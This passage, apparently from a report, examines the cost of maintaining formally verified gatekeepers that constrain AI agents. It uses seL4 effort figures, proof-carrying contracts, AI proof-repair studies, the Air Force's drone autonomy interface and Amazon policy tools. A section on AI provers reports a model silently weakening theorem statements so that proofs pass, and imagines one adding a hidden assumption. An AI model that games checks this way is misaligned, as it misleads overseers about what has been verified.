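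Cryptographic algorithms also have exact, public definitions. For a given key and message, a standard encryption method has one correct result, so a laboratory can send a module thousands of inputs and automatically compare its outputs with the correct ones. Two modules that pass can decrypt each other's messages, so a buyer can more easily replace one supplier's module with another's. No comparable reference exists for a rule such as "don't send private code to outsiders", because organisations disagree about what is private and who counts as an outsider. Two gatekeepers could each have a valid proof and still make different decisions, because their suppliers wrote the rule differently.

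Shared definitions also spread the cost. Hundreds of vendors used module 2.0, and if 300 of them had split a validation costing a third of a million dollars, each would have paid about $1,100. A hospital with its own rules for urgent referrals would have to pay for the whole certificate itself.

Some rules for AI systems are like cryptographic standards in that many institutions could share them. Many grid operators, for example, could use the same program to enforce the rated loads of their power lines. For gatekeepers like that, a stable interface and quick approval of corrections might prevent most of the problems OpenSSL had. But most rules about how an AI agent should behave have no agreed wording and no body to maintain them, so each institution would have to write, certify and revise its own.

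## What it costs to change a verified gatekeeper and its specification

An institution will eventually revise its rules, add tools or replace equipment. Any of these changes can break part of a gatekeeper's proof, and repairing the proof can take much longer than editing the program.

### What each kind of change breaks

The table sorts changes by how much of the existing evidence remains valid after each one. The table is based on the proofs and certification rules already described, though a particular authority may ask for more evidence.

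| Change | What still holds | What needs new work | Who has to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, same actions | The whole proof | Tests of performance and of anything the specification leaves to the model | The institution, and any authority that assesses the model |
| New tool or type of action | Proofs about the old actions, if the new one doesn't interfere with them | The interface, a description of the action's effects, and a proof that it respects every rule | The owner of the specification and the certifying authority |
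| Changed environment | The proof, but its assumptions may be false | The world model, the safe region and often the fallback | Engineers who can vouch for the new description, and the certifying authority |
| Changed rule | Proofs about what each action does | The specification, and the proof that every action respects it | Whoever is responsible for the policy, and the certifying authority |

Some rule changes take almost no work if engineers plan for them. The argument for the payments cap works for a cap of any size. If engineers prove it in that general form, the company can raise the cap from £50,000 to £60,000 by editing one number. Lowering the cap takes more care. If the company cuts it to £40,000 at noon, after paying out £42,000 that day, the total already exceeds the new limit, so the change has to wait until the next morning, when the daily total resets to zero.

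A changed environment is harder to notice. If the company opens a second bank account whose payments never reach the ledger, a proof checker still accepts the proof, because the proof assumes the ledger is accurate. But the company can no longer rely on the cap. Somebody therefore has to review the assumptions whenever the environment changes.

More capable models create demand for new actions, which the old gatekeeper must block until engineers extend it. A new payments agent might, for example, negotiate discounts in return for standing orders, which pay a supplier a fixed amount every week.

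Adding standing orders to the form and the gatekeeper might take a day's programming. Updating the proof would be harder, because it relied on each day's total starting at zero. With standing orders, a day could begin with £12,000 already committed, and orders approved in different weeks could fall due together. Engineers would have to replace the claim about today's total with a claim about every future day's total, then check ordinary payments against it too.

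### Measured costs from seL4

The effort involved is best documented for seL4, the core program of an operating system. Its job resembles a gatekeeper's because it controls which other programs may use memory and other resources. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the original proof took 200,000 lines to cover 7,500 lines of C code, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code.

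*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that the kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write and 20.5 to prove correct. About 9 of the 20.5 went into general tools, and the paper estimates that a similar kernel would need only 6 person-years of proof. The whole project cost $362 per line of code, and Klein and colleagues expected a repeat to cost $127. At those rates, a 500-line gatekeeper would cost about $64,000 to $181,000. A payments cap is probably easier to verify per line than an operating system.

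They also recorded what later changes cost.

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day's programming | 2–3 days |
| New call that runs a short sequence of existing ones | 1 day's design and programming | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
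| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The amount of new code is a poor predictor of how long re-verification takes. Adding interrupts and the features that came with them modified about 12% of the existing prototype and added another 37%, while adding reply capabilities changed less than 5% of the code but took about half as long to re-verify. A reply capability is a single-use permission to answer a message, which the kernel creates when the message arrives and deletes after use. The existing proofs relied on strict conditions for creating and deleting permissions, and some of those conditions did not hold for reply capabilities, so the team had to change facts that the proofs used throughout the kernel. Adding standing orders would require similar changes to the payments proof.

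The effort needed to add a rule can be equally hard to predict. Klein and colleagues needed 7.4 person-months to prove integrity, which limits what one program can alter in another's memory, and 40.7 to prove confidentiality, which limits what one program can learn about another. They spent 18.5 of those 40.7 person-months rewriting the specification and repairing older proofs. The old specification had left some of the kernel's choices open, and the team had to settle them to prove confidentiality.

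Re-verification also delayed improvements. The verified kernel took 227 processor cycles to pass a short message, while the best unverified version took 188. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but the returns on that work were diminishing. Developers tried changes in an experimental branch and moved them into the main kernel only after discussing them with the verification team. Critics of gatekeepers predict such delays, though here the proof caused them rather than a certificate.

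In return, the team no longer had to fix programming errors in the verified code. A developer wrote on the seL4 mailing list that the team had been updating the proofs continually since 2009 and that keeping this up didn't look like a problem. However, anyone who wanted a verified feature outside the team's own plans had to provide enough money to make the work worthwhile.

These figures allow a harder test of the break-even formula. In the earlier example, a gatekeeper cost 400 units to certify and reduced the cost of each of ten model changes from 100 to 20. Suppose every new model also brings an action that requires an update to the gatekeeper, and each update costs a fraction r of the original 400. The total is then

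200 + 400 + 10 × 400r = 600 + 4,000r,

which is less than 1,000 only if r is below 10%. The new seL4 call cost well under 1% of the original proof effort, and reply capabilities cost 17%. A gatekeeper would therefore still pay for itself if most new actions were like the new call, but not if they were like reply capabilities. This assumes that approval costs fall along with the proof work, which the validation queues for cryptographic modules give reason to doubt.

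The seL4 figures come from the experts who built the kernel and predate today's AI tools. Another team would probably have taken longer, and a team working now might be faster.

### Reusing a proof after a change

Engineers rarely have to redo a whole proof after a change. The seL4 team runs its proofs through an automatic checker after every change, and the checker identifies the parts that no longer hold. Fixing those parts is called proof repair. Incremental verification reuses work from the old proof to speed up the new one.

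This matters for gatekeepers that contain a neural network, for example one that estimates distances from camera images. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) builds on a standard method called branch and bound. The verifier tries to prove a property for a whole range of inputs at once. If its estimate is too rough, it splits the range and tries each part separately, and it may have to split many times. Normally it repeats the entire search for every new network.

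Ugare and colleagues' tool, IVAN, uses the earlier proof instead. A slightly adjusted network behaves like the original on most inputs, so the splits that worked before are likely to be useful again. IVAN probably saves less work as the networks diverge, and it might save very little if an institution replaced the gatekeeper's network with an unrelated one.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, reduce the work of changing a rule by moving much of the proof to the moment of action. Most gatekeepers need an advance proof that every action they permit is safe. In this design, the agent supplies a proof with each action, and a program called the Airlock checks it. The Airlock works out what the agent must prove from the agreed constraint C, a model D of what the tool can do, and the information the agent can see. For every state s that fits this information, the agent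 has to show that

if D allows s′ during or after the action, then s′ satisfies C.

The tool's model must also cover the requested action, so an agent can't pass the check by asking for something the model leaves out.

In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family with a budget of €2,000. If the agent has committed €1,500 and wants a room for €450, it must prove that the fees can't exceed €50. If the family raises the budget to €2,500, the agent must prove a different statement, but the Airlock's proof checker doesn't need to be verified again. Someone still has to prove that the Airlock's control step, which works like a fallback between the agent's actions, satisfies the new constraint.

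The design makes it more important that a replacement model be good at finding proofs. An agent that can't find proofs gets no work done, however safe its proposals are. An institution could give the agent a separate proving program, but would then have another component to maintain.

New tools come in modules with their own models and proofs. To combine a payments module with a booking module, engineers keep both sets of proofs and check that neither module causes changes that the other's proofs exclude. For example, an earlier payment may still produce a charge while the agent books a hotel. This causes no trouble if the payments module's description allows for charges while the module is idle.

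Records that connect two modules need a further check. Suppose engineers add a register of completed purchases. If an entry means that the hotel is still holding the room, a cancellation makes it false even though no program has changed the register. An entry that means only that the hotel issued a confirmation stays true after a cancellation.

Ciliberto and colleagues arrange the conditions behind these proofs in a tree and name a party responsible for each condition that no proof covers. If a payment provider changes its access policy, engineers can trace that condition to the proofs and contracts that use it and leave the others alone. The tree would have helped the company with the second bank account, provided that somebody reported the new account. The savings are plausible but unproven, because the researchers checked their theory in Lean but left measuring how quickly agents find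 proofs and how much reuse modules allow to future work.

### AI and proof maintenance

AI systems can now write many formal proofs, so some researchers expect that maintaining proofs will take little effort too. In the second version of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* thesis, published in May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann acknowledges that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size and bets that AI tools will change this. The programme's planned toolkit would accept changes together with their proofs and check new facts without rechecking everything already stored. Ammann presents these as aims for a programme that ends in late 2027, and the thesis reports no measurements of how much work maintenance takes.

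Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, rewrote small verified programs without changing their behaviour, then checked whether the old proofs still worked. After structural changes, such as moving part of a program into a helper function, only 4.3% of human-written proofs still worked, compared with 13.3% to 26.8% for three specialised AI provers. Many of the human proofs began by expanding the program's definition. After the move, that definition contained only a call to the helper, so the next step of the proof no longer applied.

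Most of these failures were easy to fix. Changing a single name repaired 51 of the 54 human-written proofs eligible for this repair, and 58 of 85 AI-written ones. Mandiga and Li caution that they measured whether unchanged proofs still worked, not how much work maintenance takes. The programs with human-written proofs were also very short, with a median of one line. The AI provers were small open models that proved at most 16.4% of the original tasks in five attempts, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest current systems can do.

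Larger projects have had more trouble. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), a language model produced proofs for a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Repairing the proofs was slow, and fixing one error often introduced another. The model only edited files and ran the checker, without seeing the intermediate state of a proof, so better tools might make repairs somewhat easier.

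*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes similar work on a garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a program no longer needs. OpenAI's programming agent Codex did better when it could follow existing patterns than when the proof needed a new structure. If that holds for gatekeepers, AI will help most with changes that already took little effort, such as seL4's small optimisations. Changes that require a new central claim, such as standing orders, would still need experts.

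### Why the specification remains the slow step

An AI prover can also make a proof easier by changing what it proves. The model in the compiler project silently did this with some statements. The changes became apparent only when the project reached the top-level theorem, which needed the original versions. The payments company might have no such theorem to reveal the problem. If it asked an AI system to extend the proof to standing orders, the system could add the assumption that no standing orders fall due today. The proof checker would accept the result, but the proof would not cover days when standing orders do fall due.

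These changes can accumulate. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a project on a pair of water tanks that began with nine files of definitions and theorem statements. ChatGPT helped look for the missing proofs. A later comparison with the original outline showed that edits that each seemed acceptable at the time had changed the definitions, the assumptions and the project's public claims.

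One remedy is to restrict what the AI system may edit. *CAPRI* (2026) treats the language model as untrusted and gives it a proof to repair, along with a list of protected text. The proof assistant Isabelle checks the proof, and a separate program checks that the model changed only the permitted part. Together, these checks are in effect a gatekeeper for the language model. They work when the specification should stay the same, but when the company wants a new rule, someone has to unlock the specification and decide what it should say.

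People make mistakes in specifications too. NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre where the seL4 work began, counted about 150 errors in the specification, roughly as many as in the design or the C code. The proof exposed them because it compared the specification with a separately developed design, and where the two disagreed, at least one was wrong. The same error in both could have gone unnoticed. If an AI system wrote both the specification and the program for a company from the same misunderstanding, the company would lose much of this protection.

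Ciliberto and colleagues give an example of a specification that is precise but wrong. A travel contract requires a flight and a hotel, but not that their dates match. An agent could prove that every booking respects the contract and still arrange a useless trip. They suggest that AI systems could draft specifications and look for such cases, but the parties would still have to decide what they want.

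AI systems don't yet reliably translate intentions into formal statements. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 227 graduate-level mathematical statements, in which an agent using GPT-5.2 produced a version that the proof assistant could process in 87.2% of cases, but one that was faithful to the original meaning in only 57.7%. About a third of the versions that the proof assistant could process were therefore wrong. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer still needs a way to tell which statements are faithful.

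Che and colleagues' tool, ProofPatch, helps with this review. A reviewer can have it remove an assumption and search for a counterexample or a proof that the assumption was unnecessary. The assumption that standing orders never fall due today would be an obvious one to test. On 1,527 statements that people had already labelled, 88% to 96% of those the tool flagged as unfaithful really were.

The tool also records which definitions each review relied on. In one example, a programmer rewrites a function that moves a number into a given range. Every proof still works, but the function now behaves differently when the range is empty. ProofPatch sends back six of the seven earlier reviews, including reviews of two theorems that depend on the function only indirectly. A text comparison would have shown no change to any of those theorems.

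Most reviews don't have to be repeated after ordinary changes. Che and colleagues simulated 12,898 review decisions across 229 pairs of successive versions of Lean's mathematics library, and the tool sent back 118 of them, or 0.9%, for another review. Methods that compared only text either missed at least 38 of those 118 or sent back at least 13 times as many decisions as the tool did. A mathematics library may be more stable than a bank's fraud rules, and the simulation didn't measure how long a real review takes.

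Suppose the company's finance staff and auditors take four weeks to agree on and review a new payments rule, and engineers take another six weeks to prove that the updated gatekeeper enforces it. If AI cut the proof to a day, the update would take a little over four weeks instead of ten, not counting any certification. Speeding up the proof further would save less than a day. Ammann expects people's attention to shift toward specifications and assumptions, because as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on these, and people have to understand and audit them.

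ProofPatch ties each review to a particular version of Lean and of the libraries it uses. After an upgrade to any of these, a person must recheck every review of the affected file. An institution with hundreds of reviewed rules might put off the upgrade and become tied to an old version of its proof tools, even if its record of reviews is good.

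## Who owns the interface, the specification and the evidence

Proofs, reviews and certificates tie an institution to particular software, but how much this harms it depends partly on who controls the software. An institution that owns its gatekeeper still has to pay for new versions, but no supplier can use that cost to charge it more.

On a third view, dependence does move from the model to the boundary around it, but it does much less harm if the boundary is publicly owned or open to everyone. The US Air Force argues this about its combat drones. In its *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026), Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the service's fighter purchases, says that tests of a shared interface with several companies prove "we are not locked into a single solution or a single vendor".

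An organisation can own the interface without owning the specification or the evidence. A hospital might own the form through which an AI model submits drug orders, while a supplier owns the dosage rules and the test records that support the certificate. The hospital could then switch models easily but still be unable to leave the supplier.

### A government-owned interface for combat drones

The Air Force wants about 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. Each carries two layers of software. Flight software handles basic operations and keeps the aircraft safe. Mission software, which one officer called "essentially the pilot in the seat", works out how to perform a complex task after a pilot in a crewed aircraft gives it basic directions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

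The government owns the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which separates mission software from the aircraft and sets a common standard for connecting them. Any company's mission software should then work with any compliant aircraft. Without a standard, engineers might have to adapt every program to every type of aircraft, so six programs and ten types of aircraft would take 60 integrations. With a standard, they would take 16 if each program and each type of aircraft had to meet it only once.

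Mission software corresponds to the wrapped model, and flight software performs some of the functions of a gatekeeper and fallback. The Air Force hasn't said that the flight software checks every command against a written specification, or that anyone has proved the software correct. The case is therefore useful evidence about who owns a boundary, but it doesn't test a verified gatekeeper.

The Air Force published the standard in July 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* (2026) says that the separation allows rapid updates to mission software without affecting airworthiness. Supporters of gatekeepers want civil regulators to accept the same reasoning. But the Air Force can act on it alone because it judges the airworthiness of its own aircraft, while a hospital or an airline has to persuade a regulator.

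### Two programs in one flight

On 24 February 2026, a prototype of Anduril's YFQ-44A drone took off and flew itself to a designated point. There, Shield AI's mission software, Hivemind, took over and worked through a series of test tasks. The drone then switched in flight to Anduril's own mission software, Lattice, which completed the same tasks before the drone landed.

The other prototype, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, had flown earlier that month with Sidekick, a program from Collins Aerospace. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) reports that the aircraft carried out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours. By May, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, Sidekick and Hivemind had each flown on both companies' prototypes. A test aircraft from a third manufacturer,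 Northrop Grumman, had also flown with Hivemind and then switched back to Northrop's own program.

The February switch is better evidence of interchangeability than the X-62A VISTA flights, because Hivemind and Lattice attempted the same tasks in the same aircraft on the same day, while the X-62A's two sets of agents did different jobs. But the switch was a demonstration, and the companies that ran it described the results without comparing how well the two programs performed.

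As with the X-62A, the switch was quick because engineers had already done the work on the ground. Anduril and Shield AI had worked closely together for several months. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) describes many rounds of simulation and hardware tests. It quotes an Anduril executive who called integrating another company's software a "significant technical endeavor" and credited A-GRA with making it fast. The Air Force advertises swaps "in hours rather than months", which is plausible only after that work is done, whoever owns the interface.

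In February, the Air Force also wasn't considering Lattice for Increment 1, the first group of aircraft it planned to buy. The flight therefore showed that engineers could change the software, but not yet that the Air Force could choose between the two programs as a customer.

### What the Air Force bought

The production contracts of June 2026 gave the Air Force that choice. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes separate purchases of aircraft and mission software. General Atomics and Anduril will build the aircraft. For six years, the Air Force can buy mission software licences from any of six companies in a supplier pool. It awarded production options to three of them, Collins, Shield AI and Anduril, so the company whose software had not been in contention in February was now competing.

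All six suppliers must keep their software compliant with A-GRA. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its crews' needs, judged partly from their feedback. A supplier can therefore lose money by neglecting the Air Force after winning its business, which gives the Air Force some protection that the buyer in Farrell and Klemperer's model lacks.

But the competition will soon narrow. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the three companies have six months to improve their programs. The Air Force will then keep one or two for another six months and make a single choice in summer 2027. In late September, Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones* quoted Helfrich as saying a selection was "getting close".

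After that choice, the other five companies will still be in the pool, but they will have less reason to keep testing their programs on the latest aircraft, and the winner will gain experience that they lack. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports Shield AI's account of two recent tests, in which Hivemind followed directives from the pilot of an F-22 fighter and flew several drones in formation. A rival that joined in 2029 would have the same published interface but would have to catch up on years of such work. The Air Force could reduce this gap by paying a second supplier to stay ready.

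Under the June announcement, the flight software still comes with the aircraft, so the table shows two very different levels of freedom.

| Part | Who controls it | How the Air Force could change supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The government | It already owns the standard |
| Mission software | Each company in the pool | Buy a licence from another company |
| Flight software | The maker of the aircraft | Buy the other maker's aircraft, or negotiate a replacement |

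In April, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff, and General Atomics' prototypes stopped flying for about six weeks until a software fix was ready. Air & Space Forces Magazine doesn't say which software was at fault. If it was the flight software, the Air Force couldn't have ended the pause by switching from Sidekick to Hivemind. It did have a second aircraft from another maker, but that is a much more expensive backup than a second software package.

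Anduril could also supply both sides of the interface. If it wins in 2027, it will provide the mission software for both types of aircraft while also building one of them. The public standard would still let the Air Force bring in another software supplier, but until it did, Anduril would control most of the software on its own aircraft.

### Open systems without a cost estimate

Public ownership of an interface costs money at the start, and the US military has rarely calculated whether it pays off. *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, a January 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 20 weapons programmes. US law requires such programmes, as far as practicable, to use a modular open systems approach, which divides a weapon into parts connected by standard interfaces so that independent suppliers can compete to replace each part.

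Fourteen of the 20 programmes reported using the approach to at least some extent. None had formally analysed its costs and benefits, because defence policy didn't explicitly require it. Officials gave GAO two analyses of the long-term benefits, an unvalidated one from a consultant and another done as part of a graduate programme.

The new radar for the B-52 bomber shows what such an analysis might have covered. Its managers first planned an open design that could take new technology through 2050 and beyond. They were then told to use an existing radar, and estimated that making it open would cost $40 million to $60 million. They dropped the idea, partly to save time, but test failures and other problems later delayed the programme by ten months. If an open design made each later upgrade $10 million cheaper, it would pay for itself after four to six upgrades. Because the managers relied on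 an informal judgement, nobody knows whether they were right to drop the open design.

Two missile programmes may eventually provide a better test, because both adapt the same older missile. The Navy's programme decided it couldn't afford an open design and didn't acquire the data rights it would need for one. GAO warns that upgrades to the Navy's missile may take longer and cost more as a result. The Air Force's programme also wanted to keep the existing proprietary parts, but its leaders insisted on an open design and paid for the rights. Officials expect this to add time and cost now but save both later. Auditors could compare what the upgrades cost once each missile has had a few.

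An institution that wants an open gatekeeper should therefore negotiate for the interface before it chooses a supplier. Programmes told the Defense Department in 2023 that opening an existing system was costly because they had to pay for new engineering and data rights. GAO says a system doesn't need open standards everywhere, but recommends them for connections to other systems and to parts that are likely to change, fail or need replacement. The interface between a gatekeeper and an AI model is one of these connections.

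Open standards can also become so numerous that they are no longer shared. In an October 2024 briefing, U.S. Air Force (2024) officials described more than 20 years of work on dozens of open standards by separate offices and industry groups that had little contact with one another. The reference architectures are meant to organize this work. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reports that A-GRA's sister standard for mission systems absorbs two earlier standards. Suppliers who built to those now have to follow the new one, so even a publicly owned interface can force its users to switch standards.

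A standard can spread without being required once enough suppliers know it. Air Force officials told GAO that companies had begun to use the service's weapons standard in bids to the Navy, which hadn't required it. The Air Force had made this easier by supplying standard contract language and tools that test whether a part fits the interface. A publisher of an open gatekeeper interface could do the same. But programme officials said a public interface may help attackers find weaknesses, and the publisher would have to accept that risk.

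### Commercial policy layers

Most companies will buy a product that enforces their rules on AI agents, rather than have a government-owned interface. Their freedom to leave that product depends on whether the rules, the proofs and the records of past decisions still work elsewhere. Two Amazon products differ on this.

Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what. Amazon released it as open source in 2023. The payments company could write one Cedar rule that lets its agent pay approved suppliers and another that forbids any single payment above £5,000. If a request matches both rules, the prohibition overrides the permission. Cedar's developers used Lean to prove this and other properties of a mathematical model of the program that applies the rules. They also run large numbers of random tests to check that the real program agrees with the model.

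The company can copy its rules and run the same open program on its own computers or with another cloud provider. The proofs about that program remain valid because they don't depend on who runs it. But Cedar stores nothing between requests, so the company's own software has to supply the day's total before a Cedar rule can enforce the £50,000 cap. The company has to move that software too, along with any argument that it counts correctly.

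Cedar's open-source license reduces the company's dependence on Amazon more than its dependence on Cedar. If the company rewrote 200 rules in another language, it would have to show that each new rule permits and forbids the same things as the old one. The language has become a design rule, but nobody can charge the company for using it.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service for running AI models, became generally available in 2025. They turn a policy written in ordinary language, such as a refund policy, into logical rules that the customer can review. When an AI model answers a question, a language model translates the answer into logic, and a solver tests it against the rules. At launch, the service only reported its findings, so the customer's own software had to act as the gatekeeper and decide whether to block the answer.

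A customer can export the logical rules, but the translation from language to logic runs on Amazon's service. Another provider's translator might translate "the customer returned the item last month" as a return within 30 days, while Amazon's left the number of days open. The same rules could then approve an answer on one service and not on the other. A customer who switched would have to measure the new translator's error rate, as with any learned classifier.

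Old decisions are also hard to use elsewhere if the company has recorded only "allowed" or "refused". To repeat a Cedar decision, it needs the request, the rules in force and the data those rules used. With these records, anyone with the same version of Cedar can get the same result. For a Bedrock check, the company would also need the logical translation of the answer. An auditor could then check the solver's conclusion with another solver, but would still have to judge whether the translation was faithful. A company can test how much it depends on its supplier by replaying a month of recorded decisions on a copy of the gatekeeper that the supplier doesn't run.

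### Evidence that other organisations will accept

Even complete records are worth little if nobody else relies on them, because a proof's value depends on who will act on it. Nora Ammann's 2026 version of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* thesis treats getting others to rely on proofs as an open research problem for the programme, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds. Ammann wants a regulator to be able to rely on a vendor's proof, and one engineering team to be able to rely on another's.

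The recipient of a proof needs a reason to believe that it is about the system in question. Suppose the payments company asks its bank for a higher credit limit and sends a proof that its agent can't spend more than £50,000 a day. The bank can run the proof through a checker, but it then has to find out whether the company is really running the program in the proof and whether the ledger is accurate. A fingerprint of the code, like the one OpenSSL published for its certified module, can help the bank identify the program, but it can't show that a manager records every telephone payment in the ledger.

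A gatekeeper supplier may also want to keep its code from competitors, and a company may want to keep its fraud rules from its bank. Ammann points to zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, and to methods for tracing where software came from. She says adapting them to this purpose needs more work. Until that work is done, a customer that wants to take its evidence to another supplier may need the first supplier's permission.

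To avoid such problems, ARIA makes its own tools open source or permissively licensed by default. Applications that teams build with those tools may still have proprietary parts. Ammann lists the long-term maintenance and governance of the open tools among the questions the programme hasn't settled. This mattered to OpenSSL's users when the project decided for a time not to pay for a new validation, because their right to copy the code didn't provide anyone to do the work.

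In its original thesis, the programme aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely", and that the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Faster progress in AI also led the programme to move £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and verification.

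This is one programme's judgement about politics and timing, and it isn't evidence that gatekeepers are bad engineering. It does weaken the third view for institutions that work across borders. A company that sells a wrapped AI system in four countries may have to satisfy four authorities that require different evidence. A publicly owned boundary seems more likely within one country, one industry or, as with the Air Force, one very large buyer.

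### Who may amend a shared specification

The Air Force's public page about A-GRA doesn't explain who may amend the standard. The government owns it, so the government presumably decides. That can work when the owner is also the only customer, but suppliers could still have to wait for changes. If a company's new program needed to send a kind of message that the standard didn't define, the company might add a private extension. Once the Air Force's crews relied on the extension, they would be tied to that company again, even though the interface was still officially open.

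Rules about acceptable behaviour are harder to share than an interface, because an engineering committee can agree on a message format much more easily than on which hospital patients should wait. Ammann notes that specifications contain choices about how much risk to accept and how to trade one group's preferences against another's. She wants methods for the people affected to deliberate over these choices, and mathematical bargaining methods for combining their views.

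An invented example shows how the voting rule matters. Suppose 20 hospitals share a gatekeeper for urgent referrals. Certifying a new version costs 400 units, and each hospital spends another 10 adapting to it, so a change costs 600 units, or 30 per hospital. The change is worth 50 units to each hospital that needs it and nothing to the others.

| Hospitals that need the change | Total benefit | Worth the cost of 600? | Majority vote | Unanimous vote |
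|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| 11 | 550 | No | Passed | Rejected |
| 19 | 950 | Yes | Passed | Rejected |

A majority can impose a change that costs more than it is worth, while a requirement of unanimity lets one hospital block a change that would help the other 19. Rejecting the change wanted by the five hospitals in the first row is right for the group, but it leaves those five with a rule that doesn't suit them. A separate version for the five would cost them 450 and bring them only 250, and with separate gatekeepers each would pay 400 for a change worth 50.

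A shared specification could contain only the rules that every hospital needs and let each hospital add its own. But as on the X-62A, added rules can only tighten the shared ones. If the shared rules required a doctor to approve every urgent referral, a small hospital with no doctor on duty at night couldn't make an exception. The shared rules therefore have to be loose enough for the hospital that needs the most freedom, and hospitals that want more protection have to write and certify the extra rules themselves.

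A mistake in a single public standard also affects every hospital that uses it. If the shared rules omitted a dangerous drug interaction, the gatekeepers in all 20 hospitals would miss it, whereas 20 separate specifications would probably not all have the same gap. But 20 hospitals have more people to notice the omission, and one correction would fix every gatekeeper. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the owner of the standard can issue a correction and get it approved.

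An open licence would let dissatisfied hospitals copy the specification and amend it without the owner's consent. But their version would start without a certificate, and without the original supplier's test records they might have to repeat all the work that went into certifying the original.
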